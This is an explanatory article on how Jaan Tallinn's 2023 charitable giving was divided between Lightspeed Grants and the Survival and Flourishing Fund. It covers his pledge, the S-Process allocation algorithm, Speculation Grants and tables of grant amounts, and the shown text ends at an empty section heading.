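# How Jaan Tallinn's 2023 giving was divided between Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

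## Tallinn's 2023 giving and the channels it passed through

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian engineer and investor who helped create Skype and later became a large funder of work on existential risk (the danger that something kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. TIME put him on its 2026 philanthropy list (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*).

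In 2023 Tallinn's donations funded $44 million of grants. His usual channel was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects and assesses applications for donors. In the second half of the year he also tried a new programme, Lightspeed Grants. It held a single round that summer and recommended $9.62 million of his giving, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Some of his largest gifts of the year did not go through either SFF or Lightspeed.

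### The pledge and the 2023 total

From 2020 to 2024 Tallinn's giving had a public minimum, which Tallinn announced in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*. The minimum follows the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Each year his grants had to come to at least 20,000 times the lowest price that one ether touched during that year. For 2023 the sum is:

20,000 × $1,190.03 = $23,800,600

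Using the lowest price favors the donor. Anyone holding 20,000 ether could have covered the year's commitment by selling them on any day of that year. As the year goes on, the commitment falls if the price reaches a new low, but it never rises.

Tallinn, who posts on the forum LessWrong under his first name, reported the result there in May 2024. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, jaan (2024) put his "endpoint grants" for 2023 at $44 million, or $43.2 million without software development and administration, about $20 million more than he had promised. The margin was smaller in other years: $22 million against $14.4 million in 2021, and $51 million against $42 million in 2024, the last year of the pledge, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. He would have comfortably met the 2023 commitment without the money that Lightspeed recommended, so the pledge alone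 does not explain why he tried a second channel.

"Endpoint" means that a grant counts when it reaches the organisation or person who will spend it, rather than an intermediary. Tallinn applies this rule loosely. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* includes $1.9 million for organisations that re-grant money. Tallinn admitted that some of it probably did not belong in that year's total, but he was far enough above his commitment not to care. The overview also omits a substantial project from the 2021 figures, which he said he might report retroactively in a later year. His yearly totals therefore do not exactly match the decisions he made in each year.

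In the 2021 overview, Tallinn also wrote that he would probably need to count the extra project if the price of ether held up, because SFF's selection process alone could not handle the amount he would then owe. He wrote this about a year before Lightspeed opened and did not link it to any plan for a new programme.

Tallinn's very short post on 2023 gave the total, the commitment and a link to the donation list on his website. It did not mention Lightspeed Grants or explain why he tried it. Nor did it divide the total by channel, so readers have to work out the split from what SFF and FLI published. He touched on priorities only in a reply to a reader's comment, where he wrote that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race".

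### What SFF is

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs application rounds and has people assess the applications, and donors then decide where their money goes. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, established SFF with Tallinn's support. It began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Critch had co-founded. The money for that grant came from Tallinn, who has been SFF's main donor since.

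In an SFF round, a Funder is a donor who decides how much to give and how much weight each evaluator carries. The evaluators, whom SFF calls "Recommenders", advise the Funders by reading the applications and putting values on them. Tallinn and FLI were the Funders in both 2023 rounds, and each round had six evaluators. Three of the six in the first-half round agreed to let SFF publish their names: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo.

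SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023) describes the steps. Each evaluator states how much an additional dollar would be worth to each applicant, and an algorithm turns those values into a table of grants. The evaluators then meet, vote on which applications to discuss, debate them, and revise their numbers until the last meeting ends. Meanwhile, the Funders adjust how much they defer to each evaluator, and in 2023 they could make final changes to the grant amounts.

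The method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody mildly likes, so a grant in the final table is weak evidence of what the group thought. The table is also not binding, and funders may use what they have learned to give to whomever they like, including applicants that the process did not endorse.

### Speculation Grants and SFC

A round takes months, so SFF also has Speculation Grants for applicants who cannot wait. One appointed person can approve these grants alone before the round ends. The programme started in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Critch designed it with Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone runs LessWrong and later ran Lightspeed Grants.

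A Speculation Grant is an advance on the grant a later funding round recommends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, if an applicant has already received $Y and the evaluators settle on $Z, SFF recommends a further payment of max(0, Z − Y). The applicant therefore ends up with the larger of the two amounts. In the first half of 2023, the AI safety group FAR AI had an advance of $380,000 and the evaluators recommended $1,063,000, which left $683,000 to pay. In the same period, the Centre for the Governance of AI had an advance of $315,000 and kept all of it, although the evaluators recommended only $116,000.

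The volunteers have a reason to guess well, because evaluators judge their grants in the next round. In SFF's own example, a volunteer with a budget of $200,000 recommends a grant of $50,000, which leaves $150,000. The evaluators' numbers later imply that the grant was worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best use in the round. If Tallinn has chosen to settle at three times that value, the volunteer's budget rises by $99,000, to $249,000. The budget is the amount SFF is prepared to grant on the volunteer's advice, and none of it belongs to the volunteer.

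The Survival and Flourishing Fund posted a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one reader objected to the scoring. The reader argued that if a grant's score cannot go below zero, a volunteer can profit from backing a project with a small chance of great success and a larger chance of serious harm. This seems a fair criticism of the formula, though a volunteer who cares about results or reputation has other reasons to avoid such projects.

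Tallinn's donations pay for the Speculation Grants, most of which go out through SFF's donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Companies needed another route, so Tallinn funded them through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company linked to SFF that in 2023 was still called Survival and Flourishing .Com. SFF first invited for-profit companies to apply to a round in the second half of 2023 and expected most or all of their grants to come from Tallinn through SFC, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*.

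### The first-half round

SFF's first round of 2023 was over before Lightspeed Grants existed. Applications closed on 30 January, and in its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, SFF promised the money by the end of May. Those who applied a week early could ask for a Speculation Grant of up to $200,000 from each volunteer who approved it. SFF had published its recommendations by 30 April, when Austin (2023) shared them in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, with a chart of the grants by size.

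SFF had estimated that the round would distribute about $10 million, but the Funders gave about $21 million. No earlier round had distributed more than $10 million, and SFF did not explain the increase.

The announcement lists 30 grants totalling $20.54 million. The largest, $3,247,000, went to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FAR AI received two grants totalling $3.09 million, and Lightcone Infrastructure received $1,733,000 a few months before it opened its own grant programme with Tallinn as primary funder. Speculation Grants had already paid part of the amount in nine cases and the full $69,000 for the Topos Institute. It had also paid the Centre for the Governance of AI more than the listed amount, which brings the real total to about $20.74 million.

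The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants has a column for the source of the money, and every first-half entry there reads "Jaan Tallinn". The entries add up to $20.08 million, which leaves out a $460,000 grant for the research programme PIBBSS that was in the announcement but is missing from the list. This total is not a reliable measure of Tallinn's share, because FLI was also a Funder and FLI's own records contradict the column.

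Four of the grant pages that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2023 match entries that SFF credits to Tallinn alone: *Alignment Research Center* (2023), *FAR AI, Inc* (2023), *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023) and *Center for AI Safety, Inc* (2023).

| Recipient | Amount in SFF's list | FLI's own record | Left for Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (Evals Team) | $3,247,000 | $1,401,000 | $1,846,000 |
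| FAR AI (the larger of its two grants) | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 | $170,000 |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | $500,000 | $598,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | $22,000 | $0 |
| Total | $6,395,000 | $3,781,000 | $2,614,000 |

Two of the remainders can be checked, and both came from Tallinn. His donation list includes a gift of exactly $1,846,000 for the Alignment Research Center's team. The $170,000 left over at FAR AI exactly matches the Speculation Grant that FAR AI had received in advance, which Tallinn funded. The source column is wrong for these entries.

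Without FLI's $3.78 million, Tallinn's part of the round is at most $17.0 million and may well be lower. Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* lists five more recipients that also appear in SFF's first-half table, including the research company Ought and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Those five entries in SFF's table total $2.16 million. If FLI funded all of them in full, Tallinn's part falls to about $14.8 million. It could be lower still, because FLI describes its page as a selection of its grants, but $15 million to $17 million looks about right.

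### Gifts outside both rounds

The two SFF announcements for 2023 give totals of $21 million and $21.29 million, the second including Lightspeed's part. Together they make $42.3 million, which is temptingly close to the $43.2 million that Tallinn reported. The match is a coincidence, since both totals contain FLI's money. Taking off only the $3.78 million identified above leaves $38.5 million, so at least $4.7 million of Tallinn's year must have come from somewhere else. (Payment dates blur this a little, because a grant that SFF announced late in 2023 may have reached its recipient in 2024.)

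His donation list shows where some of it went. A reader called Diziet picked out the ten largest gifts of 2023 and posted them in the comments under the overview by jaan. They come to $14.0 million, almost a third of the year's giving. Comparing them with the first-half table and with the second-half table from Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gives this picture:

| Gift | Amount | Where it appears |
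|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | Neither table |
| Alignment Research Center (Evals Team) | $1,846,000 | First half |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | First half |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | First half |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | First half |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $1,159,000 | First half |
| Carnegie Mellon University (Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab) | $1,000,000 | Neither table |
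| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Tegmark group) | $1,000,000 | Second half, as Tallinn's own decision |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | Neither table |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | Second half |

Three of the ten gifts, worth $4.8 million and including the largest of the year, appear in neither table. Two of the three funded work on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together where their interests differ.

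The gift to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is in the table, but the evaluators did not choose the amount. Tallinn awarded the $1 million on his own before the second round had finished. The S-Process then recommended $223,000 for the same research group, and SFF kept the larger amount and published both figures.

SFF's rules allow Funders to make gifts like these on their own. In 2024 SFF formalized this kind of giving by setting up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. Tallinn did not explain in his overview how he chose the Cooperative AI Foundation, Carnegie Mellon or Meridian Prime in 2023.

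## Why Lightspeed Grants was started and how it chose projects

Lightspeed Grants opened for applications on 7 June 2023, about three weeks before the deadline for SFF's second-half round. Tallinn was the main funder of both, so people seeking his money that summer could apply to both. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightspeed, gave several reasons for wanting a second channel, but Tallinn does not seem to have given any publicly.

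### The offer

In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) announced a budget of $5 million and invited requests for between $5,000 and $5 million. He expected the application to take one or two hours. For people who tend to agonise over applications, Lightcone held a video call every Thursday where they could fill in the form and ask questions.

Individuals, charities, and projects with no charity behind them could apply. If an applicant needed a charity to receive the money, Hack Club Bank would act as one for a fee. Habryka told one reader that a PhD would probably qualify.

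He wanted projects that might change humanity's long-run future, and named four areas: preventing an AI catastrophe, preventing new pathogens, helping important decision-makers reason better, and finding considerations that would change how people think about the future. He also expected to fund several projects outside these areas. He listed seven earlier grants by other funds as models, ranging from $13,000 for a group developing self-administered COVID vaccines to $524,000 for FAR AI.

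Applicants would hear back around the start of August, at most 60 days after the launch. Someone who applied on the last day, 6 July, would wait about a month. Those who asked for a "venture grant" would get an answer within 14 days.

One reader asked why people should believe these dates, given how often effective altruist organisations had missed their own deadlines. Habryka thought the question was fair. He was confident about the August date and expected to meet the 14-day promise too, though he might have to turn many people down to do it.

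### Habryka's reasons

Habryka had been making grants for more than five years, both at SFF and at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives out pooled donations. He thought grantmakers served applicants badly, with needlessly complicated forms and answers that could take months, often with no news in between. Delays do the most damage to small experiments, because someone who uses a first grant to find that an idea works may then have to wait months again before continuing. Habryka wanted to eventually answer most applicants within two weeks, and presented the 60-day limit as a modest start.

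Habryka was still complaining about SFF's application form in 2026. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published that year by Austin Chen, he said that applicants had to enter their answers in several places and could lose a grant by forgetting one. Chen, who had just applied himself, called it the most complicated application he had ever seen. They were describing the 2026 form, so this is only indirect evidence about 2023.

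He also complained about what he called "donor-chicken". When two donors like the same organisation, each would prefer the other to pay, so that they can spend their own money on something else. Each waits to see what the other does, and the organisation can go months without money even though both donors want to fund it.

Habryka also wanted to make giving easier for people who were new to it. He thought their options were to fund friends and acquaintances, set up something like a foundation, or give to a fund such as the LTFF and see little of how the money was spent. Lightspeed would let donors read the applications, choose which evaluators to rely on or bring their own, and fund projects directly. He expected demand because interest in the risks of AI had just risen sharply. He told Chen that the underlying problem was trust, since rich people do not want to hand most of their wealth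 to a hired stranger and so often end up relying on someone they already know well.

Competition came up as a reason for Lightspeed only when a reader said its relationship to SFF was confusing. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was a kind of spinoff, and also a way to make different methods of distributing money compete for donations from Tallinn and other funders.

Habryka later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the point of Lightspeed had been to build something through which funders other than Tallinn could give. He said it had also made Tallinn's own giving more diverse and effective, but that this was not his main motive or where he expected the big gains.

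This is a little surprising, since the launch post's list of reasons began with the experience of applicants. Habryka wrote the later comment in an exchange about the field's dependence on a few large donors, which may have affected what he stressed. But the launch post included a request for new funders near the top, and he acknowledged in 2026 that Lightspeed's publicity had concentrated on applicants. He probably cared about both finding funders and improving applicants' experience from the start, and advertised the part that would bring in applications.

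The closest thing to a reason from Tallinn is an interview from two years before the launch, Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He said that software could make philanthropy much better, and gave SFF's S-Process as his example. He was also becoming keener on funding software that companies had no incentive to build, because a donor can see fairly clearly what such a gift has achieved. A grant programme run by the people who wrote the S-Process software would fit both interests. But he was explaining why he liked SFF, which does little to explain why he would want an alternative to it.

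### From rankings to grants

Lightspeed used the S-Process, as SFF did. Habryka planned to work with the funders to choose about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and their networks. Each evaluator would use a graphical tool to show how the value of funding a project changes as the project gets more money. The first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the next $50,000 for a nicer office, so an evaluator might want to fund part of one project, move on to another, and return to the first later.

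Once the Funders had set a budget for each evaluator, the software would take four steps, which Habryka explained in a footnote:

1. The software works out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have put money into the same project, they get part of it back. If four of them each give a project $1,000, it keeps $1,000 and each evaluator gets a refund of $750.
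3. Each evaluator's refund goes to whatever that evaluator would fund next.
4. The process repeats until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

For example, two evaluators, Ruth and Sam, might each have $100,000 to give. Each wants to give $60,000 to project A. Ruth would spend her other $40,000 on project B, and Sam would spend his on project C.

| Stage | Ruth | Sam | Refund to each |
|---|---|---|---|
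| Spending alone | $60,000 to A, $40,000 to B | $60,000 to A, $40,000 to C | $30,000 |
| Spending the $30,000 | $30,000 to D | $30,000 to D | $15,000 |
| Spending the $15,000 | $15,000 to E | $15,000 to F | $0 |

Project A ends up with $60,000, the amount both evaluators thought it should have. It would have received $120,000 if they had each funded it separately, and nothing if each had held back hoping the other would pay. When five evaluators support a project, each pays only a fifth of its cost and has more left for projects the others may not want.

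The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its version a little differently, saying that the algorithm hands out some of each evaluator's money in turn. Tallinn spoke in 2021 of steps of $1,000. This would not change how Ruth and Sam split the cost of project A, but it would if Sam preferred C to A. Ruth would have put $40,000 into A by the time Sam finished funding C, and she would end up paying $50,000 of A's $60,000. With refunds, they pay $30,000 each, whichever project Sam prefers. This may only be a difference in how people explained the system, since Lightcone wrote the software for both programmes.

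Either way, an evaluator can gain by being dishonest. If Ruth knows that Sam likes A, she can leave it off her list. Sam then pays the full $60,000, A is no worse off, and Ruth has $100,000 for her other favourites instead of $70,000. Habryka told Chen that this kind of gaming was one reason Funders should decide last. They can read the evaluators' reasoning first and give less money to anyone who seems to be doing it.

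In the Future of Life Institute interview, Tallinn mentioned another safeguard. Evaluators do not know their own budgets when they rank the projects, so their rankings have to make sense for both small and large sums. This should discourage some tricks, but it does little to stop Ruth, who only needs to guess that A is popular.

Deciding last also protects the Funders. Lightspeed's Funders could change their amounts or withdraw completely after seeing all the evaluations. Lightcone kept this feature in Lightcone Commons, the platform it launched in 2026, where funders commit nothing in advance, but it changed how people share costs. Under Lightspeed's equal refunds, an evaluator with $100,000 to distribute could pay as much towards a shared project as one with $1 million. According to *Lightcone Commons*, participants in the new system pay in proportion to how much they are giving away.

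In the launch post, Habryka wrote that the method rested on assumptions that were "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

### Venture grants

An applicant who could not wait until August ticked a box and explained the urgency in a few lines. One person could then approve a venture grant immediately, without the rankings, the refunds or the Funders' final decision.

In 2023, SFF's Speculation Grant volunteers made the venture grants, using the balances they already had with SFF. Habryka said using SFF's programme was quicker than building one, and that he planned to have his own by the next round. Lightspeed's evaluators would later judge each venture grant and raise or lower the budget of whoever made it, much as SFF does with Speculation Grants.

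Applying for a venture grant carried no penalty, and applicants could still get a grant from the main round. More than 200 people asked for both. Habryka had asked applicants to request a venture grant only if a faster answer would really help them, because the volunteers could not fund very much. He also suggested that people with several possible projects enter their main idea in the main round and submit the others for a quick answer.

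### Whether the S-Process can be fast

A member of the LessWrong team liked the programme but thought "lightspeed" should mean getting money within about 24 hours, and suggested the name "Quite Fast Grants" instead.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later made a more serious objection, that the S-Process was a strange choice for a fund that was supposed to be fast. It needs every input before it can run, so one small problem can delay everyone, and as far as the commenter knew, nobody had ever run it quickly. During the round, an applicant had similarly asked whether Lightspeed could avoid a procedure that evaluates everyone before giving anyone an answer.

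Habryka replied that the commenter had misunderstood both Lightspeed and the S-Process. Both include quick grants that many people can make on their own authority, and he knew of no faster way to decide on funding.

That is a good answer for anyone who gets a quick grant, but the objection mostly still holds for the main round. Habryka told Chen that Speculation Grants exist so that applicants don't have to depend on the S-Process, which he called very slow. A fund with a completely different method for its main round could also let trusted people make quick grants. The S-Process adds a way to check their decisions afterwards.

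The delay in the main round is hard to avoid because the grants depend on one another. Until Sam has finished his rankings, nobody knows whether Ruth will pay $60,000 or $30,000 for project A, and therefore how much she has left for D and E. A late withdrawal causes a smaller version of the same problem, and Habryka called it "kind of a logistical headache". Everyone also has to wait for the Funders, who move last and may be the busiest people in the process. Lightspeed could send early rejections to applicants who had no realistic chance, but it could not promise exact amounts to the others.

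Some of the slowness comes from how SFF runs the process rather than from the algorithm. Habryka complained to Chen that SFF wants every evaluator to read every application, even though evaluators could specialise in subjects they know. He also thought one SFF round a year, the schedule in 2026, was far too few, and wanted to start with quarterly rounds and eventually decide grants every month. More frequent rounds would shorten the wait without changing how the algorithm divides the money.

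### What Lightspeed shared with SFF

In its first round, Lightspeed had the same main funder as SFF, the same basic method, software from the same developers and the same people making quick grants, but different evaluators. Habryka said that none of Lightspeed's evaluators had served in SFF's previous round or would serve in its next one, and SFF later confirmed that the two programmes had used separate groups. He therefore thought it well worth applying to both. Since one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded, a second group gave unusual projects another chance of finding a supporter.

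Applicants would also have noticed the different terms. These are the ones that Habryka and the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced beforehand:

| | Lightspeed Grants | SFF, second half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 6 July | 27 June |
| Expected size | $5 million | $9 million to $21 million |
| Who could apply | Individuals, charities, and projects without a charity | Charities and for-profit companies |
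| Main round | Answer around the start of August | Money by the end of September |
| Quick grants | Answer within 14 days | Most decisions by 25 July, most money by 29 August |

The dates for the main rounds are not quite comparable, because Lightspeed promised an answer by its date, while SFF promised the money. The difference is clearer for quick grants. SFF said money could arrive as little as a week after a request, but it aimed to settle most requests by 25 July, five weeks after its 20 June cutoff. Lightspeed promised an answer within two weeks to everyone who asked, although the same volunteers were making the decisions.

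Habryka had already made substantial changes to the software and the evaluation process, mostly ones applicants could not see, and he expected later rounds to differ much more from SFF's. So in 2023 the competition he wanted was mainly between two groups of evaluators and two standards of service. Both programmes used the S-Process, so comparing them could not show much about whether it was better than other ways of giving money away.

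## How the money was divided in the second half of 2023

SFF published Lightspeed's grants in the same table as its own at Tallinn's request. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) put the combined total at $21.29 million. That is more than the two programmes together recommended, and some of it came from FLI rather than Tallinn.

### What the total contains

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million and SFF's own S-Process recommended $9.16 million, which makes $18.78 million. The other $2.51 million is money that Speculation Grant volunteers or Tallinn himself had already awarded, over and above what the two programmes went on to recommend for the same applicants. The columns of SFF's table add up as follows:

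| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tallinn, through Lightspeed | $9,623,415 |
| Tallinn, through SFF | $7,101,000 |
| Tallinn, through SFC | $513,206 |
| FLI | $1,548,000 |
| **Recommended by the two programmes** | **$18,785,621** |
| Speculation Grants above the recommendations | $1,733,827 |
| Tallinn's gift to MIT above the recommendation | $777,000 |
| **Expected to be distributed** | **$21,296,448** |

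These sums are a few thousand dollars higher than SFF's because SFF rounded its figures.

The two programmes recommended $17.24 million of Tallinn's money, and Lightspeed decided where 56% of it should go, as calculated from the table. The early awards raise the total Tallinn was expected to pay to $19.75 million. They also replaced $450,943 of Lightspeed's recommendations, which leaves Lightspeed with $9.17 million, or 46% of that total. Lightspeed's share can therefore fairly be described as about half.

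FLI's records agree with the table, unlike in the first half of the year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) and *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) give amounts of $162,000 and $252,000, the same as those SFF attributes to FLI. The rest of FLI's money went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and The Future Society, which both work on policy.

Excluding FLI's $1.55 million also raises the estimate of what Tallinn gave outside both rounds from at least $4.7 million to at least $6.2 million, out of the $43.2 million he reported for the year.

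These figures are recommendations or intended grants, and some of the money may not have been paid out in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to distribute everything by the end of September, but FLI did not publish its two entries until 6 December. Tallinn later said some of his 2024 grants had been "slow to disburse", and he left them out of his count for the first quarter of 2025. Some of the 2023 grants could easily have been slow too.

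### Lightspeed's two tranches

Habryka announced a budget of $5 million in June. Tranche 1, the first set of awards, alone came to $5.67 million, and Tranche 2 added $3.95 million, so Lightspeed recommended almost twice what it had advertised. In its announcement, SFF does not explain the increase.

Tranche 1 went to 68 recipients. In Tranche 2, 51 of them received more, for a total of $2.04 million, and the other 17 received nothing more. Some increases were large. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, went from $195,500 to $401,627, and the Czech organisation Epistea went from $40,000 to $229,000. Many others were small, including eight of $1,000 each.

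The remaining $1.92 million of Tranche 2 went to 27 recipients that had received nothing in Tranche 1. Three of them were teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which together received $405,000. The largest award among the 27 recipients was $297,818 for the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, though an earlier Speculation Grant replaced this award.

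### Which programme decided first

The two programmes ran at the same time and had similar applicants, so there was a risk that both would fully fund the same organisation. To prevent this, SFF waited for Lightspeed's amounts and entered them into its own round. Its evaluators and Funders then settled on a target total, and SFF recommended the amount still needed to reach it.

An organisation that did well at Lightspeed could therefore expect less from SFF. If SFF's evaluators thought a project should have $500,000 and Lightspeed had already promised $300,000, the sensible recommendation was $200,000. A low SFF figure does not necessarily mean that the evaluators had a low opinion of the project.

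The exact amounts suggest that the two decisions were even more closely tied. Nearly all the Tranche 2 awards are whole thousands of dollars. There are nine exceptions, and all nine went to organisations that also got money from SFF's round. For two of them SFF printed its own amounts to the dollar, and the pieces add up to round numbers:

| Recipient | Lightspeed, Tranche 2 | Tallinn through SFF | Tallinn through SFC | Sum |
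|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $37,669 | $490,000 | $115,331 | $643,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $22,125 | $0 | $397,875 | $420,000 |

Most likely, somebody chose one total for each organisation and then split it between the programmes. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, had already received a Speculation Grant of $490,000 through SFF, so SFC would have paid the rest. If so, Lightspeed went first with Tranche 1, but the Tranche 2 amounts for organisations funded by both programmes were probably decided together with SFF's.

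The 56% is therefore a poor measure of which programme Tallinn trusted more, because it partly reflects the order in which they decided. If SFF had decided first and Lightspeed had filled the gaps, the same opinions about the same projects could have produced a noticeably different split.

It is also unclear whether Lightspeed's $9.62 million was extra money or money that SFF would otherwise have distributed. SFF distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023 and recommended only $9.16 million in the second, which looks as if Lightspeed took over part of its budget. But the four rounds before the first-half round each distributed between $8.1 million and $10 million, according to SFF. By that standard, SFF's second-half round was a normal size and Lightspeed's money was extra. SFF's forecast for the second half, $9 million to $21 million, was wide enough to fit either explanation.

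### How overlapping grants were counted

Lightspeed recommended $472,577 for FAR AI, with $411,600 in Tranche 1 and $60,977 in Tranche 2. SFF then recommended another $404,000. FAR AI had no Speculation Grant in this round, so its total is the sum of these recommendations, $876,577.

Speculation Grants can't simply be added to SFF's later recommendations, because under SFF's usual rule an applicant ends up with the larger of the two amounts. In this round SFF extended the rule to Lightspeed's Tranche 2 but not to Tranche 1, which recipients kept in addition to any other funding.

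Orthogonal, a small AI alignment research group, shows how much this could matter. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for it and SFF's evaluators recommended nothing, but a volunteer or volunteers had already approved a Speculation Grant of $275,000:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightspeed, Tranche 1 (kept) | $438,000 |
| Lightspeed, Tranche 2 (replaced by the Speculation Grant) | $55,000 |
| Speculation Grant (kept) | $275,000 |
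| **Intended total** | **$713,000** |

SFF still counted the $55,000 as part of Lightspeed's $9.62 million. It included the other $220,000 of the Speculation Grant in the $2.51 million of excess funding to avoid double counting. If the rule had covered both tranches, Orthogonal would have ended up with $493,000. SFF does not say why it treated the tranches differently. Perhaps Lightspeed had already promised or paid Tranche 1 by then.

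Speculation Grants replaced the Tranche 2 awards of three other recipients: the scholars programme, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. The scholars programme's Speculation Grant was the largest of the round, at $885,000, compared with $345,818 from Lightspeed and SFF's evaluators combined.

Twelve recipients got a total of $3.7 million in Speculation Grants. Seven received more than they were later recommended, and the excess came to $1.73 million, or 47% of the total. The rule explains some of this excess. The excess also overstates the disagreement a little, because evaluators may see less reason to recommend money for an organisation that they know has other funding. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received a Speculation Grant of $577,000 and a recommendation of only $60,000 from Tallinn through SFF, but it was also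 getting $769,000 from FLI and $226,500 from Lightspeed.

The cumulative grant list on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website is not a good source for this half-year. It adds Tranche 2 to the fund's own amounts but leaves out Tranche 1 and most of Lightspeed's smaller recipients. FAR AI is listed at $464,000 instead of $876,577. Orthogonal is listed at $55,000, the one part of its funding that a Speculation Grant replaced. The entries for Tallinn add up to $9.61 million, which is close to Lightspeed's $9.62 million but is mostly different money.

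Tallinn's own donation list also combines the two channels at least once. The $909,000 gift to the Center for AI Safety, which a reader singled out in a comment on jaan's overview, matches the sum of SFF's $893,000 and Lightspeed's $16,154, rounded down.

### The MIT gift and Lightcone's grant

Tallinn's $1 million for the Tegmark group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the largest award in the table. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the group, co-founded FLI with Tallinn. The S-Process recommended $223,000 of the $1 million, which SFF counted as part of its $9.16 million. SFF counted the other $777,000 as excess.

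SFF doesn't say whether the evaluators knew about the gift when they entered their final numbers, so the gap may not show how much they disagreed with Tallinn. FLI, the other Funder in the round, gave the group nothing.

Lightcone Infrastructure received $410,000 from Tallinn through SFF, $250,000 of it as an early Speculation Grant, and nothing through Lightspeed. Lightspeed was Lightcone's own programme, so this was probably to avoid a conflict of interest, though SFF gives no reason. Lightcone's recommended funding from SFF in 2023, including its grant from the first half of the year, was $2.14 million.

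Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the Long-Term Future Fund, where Habryka had been a grantmaker, and SFF recommended another $564,000. Because the Long-Term Future Fund re-grants its money, these may not be "endpoint" grants in Tallinn's sense.

### Who received the money

Lightspeed made many more grants than SFF, and most of them were smaller:

| | Tallinn through Lightspeed | Tallinn through SFF |
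|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 95 | 33 |
| Median | $54,900 | $96,000 |
| Mean | $101,299 | $215,182 |
| Largest | $493,000 | $893,000 |
| Grants above $500,000 | 0 | 4 |

About half of Lightspeed's grants have a person's name in the title. They include $10,600 for someone learning alignment research, $16,800 for work on the replication crisis in science and $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition. Nearly every recipient in SFF's column is an organisation, a university group or a team within a larger charity. Much of this difference arises because individuals could apply to Lightspeed, while SFF accepted only charities and companies.

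The medians probably understate how much the projects differed in size. Several of SFF's smallest grants were top-ups for organisations that had plenty of other funding. Oxford China Policy Lab's $1,000 from Tallinn came with $252,000 from FLI, and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's $12,000 came after $231,500 from Lightspeed. A typical small Lightspeed recipient had no other grants in the table.

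Eleven recipients got recommendations from both Lightspeed and Tallinn's side of SFF's round. They account for $2.2 million (23%) of the Lightspeed money and $4.4 million (57%) of what Tallinn gave through SFF and SFC. Most of Lightspeed's money therefore went to people and groups that SFF did not recommend. This is some evidence that Lightspeed reached projects that SFF would have missed, though the table doesn't show which of them had applied to SFF and been turned down.

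The two programmes also differed in what they paid for. SecureBio, SecureDNA and Technologies for Pandemic Defense, which work on preventing pandemics, received $1.44 million of Tallinn's money through SFF, about a fifth of the SFF column. Lightspeed had named new pathogens as one of its four priorities, but it gave only $32,930 to SecureDNA and nothing to the other two. Most of Lightspeed's larger grants were for work on AI.

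Lightspeed gave $138,900, or 1.4% of its total, in three grants for campaigns to pause or ban the development of advanced AI. This is a small sum given that Tallinn later said slowing the race should be the top priority, although some of the policy groups that both programmes funded may have had the same aim.

Titles are often the only information available about the smaller projects. For 68 of Lightspeed's 95 grants, covering $4.7 million, SFF left the purpose and the receiving charity blank and referred readers to a Lightspeed announcement.

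## What the Lightspeed round delivered and why it was not repeated

Lightcone never published the list of grants that SFF's table pointed to. Habryka later said that Lightcone should have, but that it had seemed less urgent once SFF published a list. He also said a retrospective might appear soon, though none seems to have followed. The best evidence about how the round went is scattered comments by Habryka and some applicants on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

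### Demand

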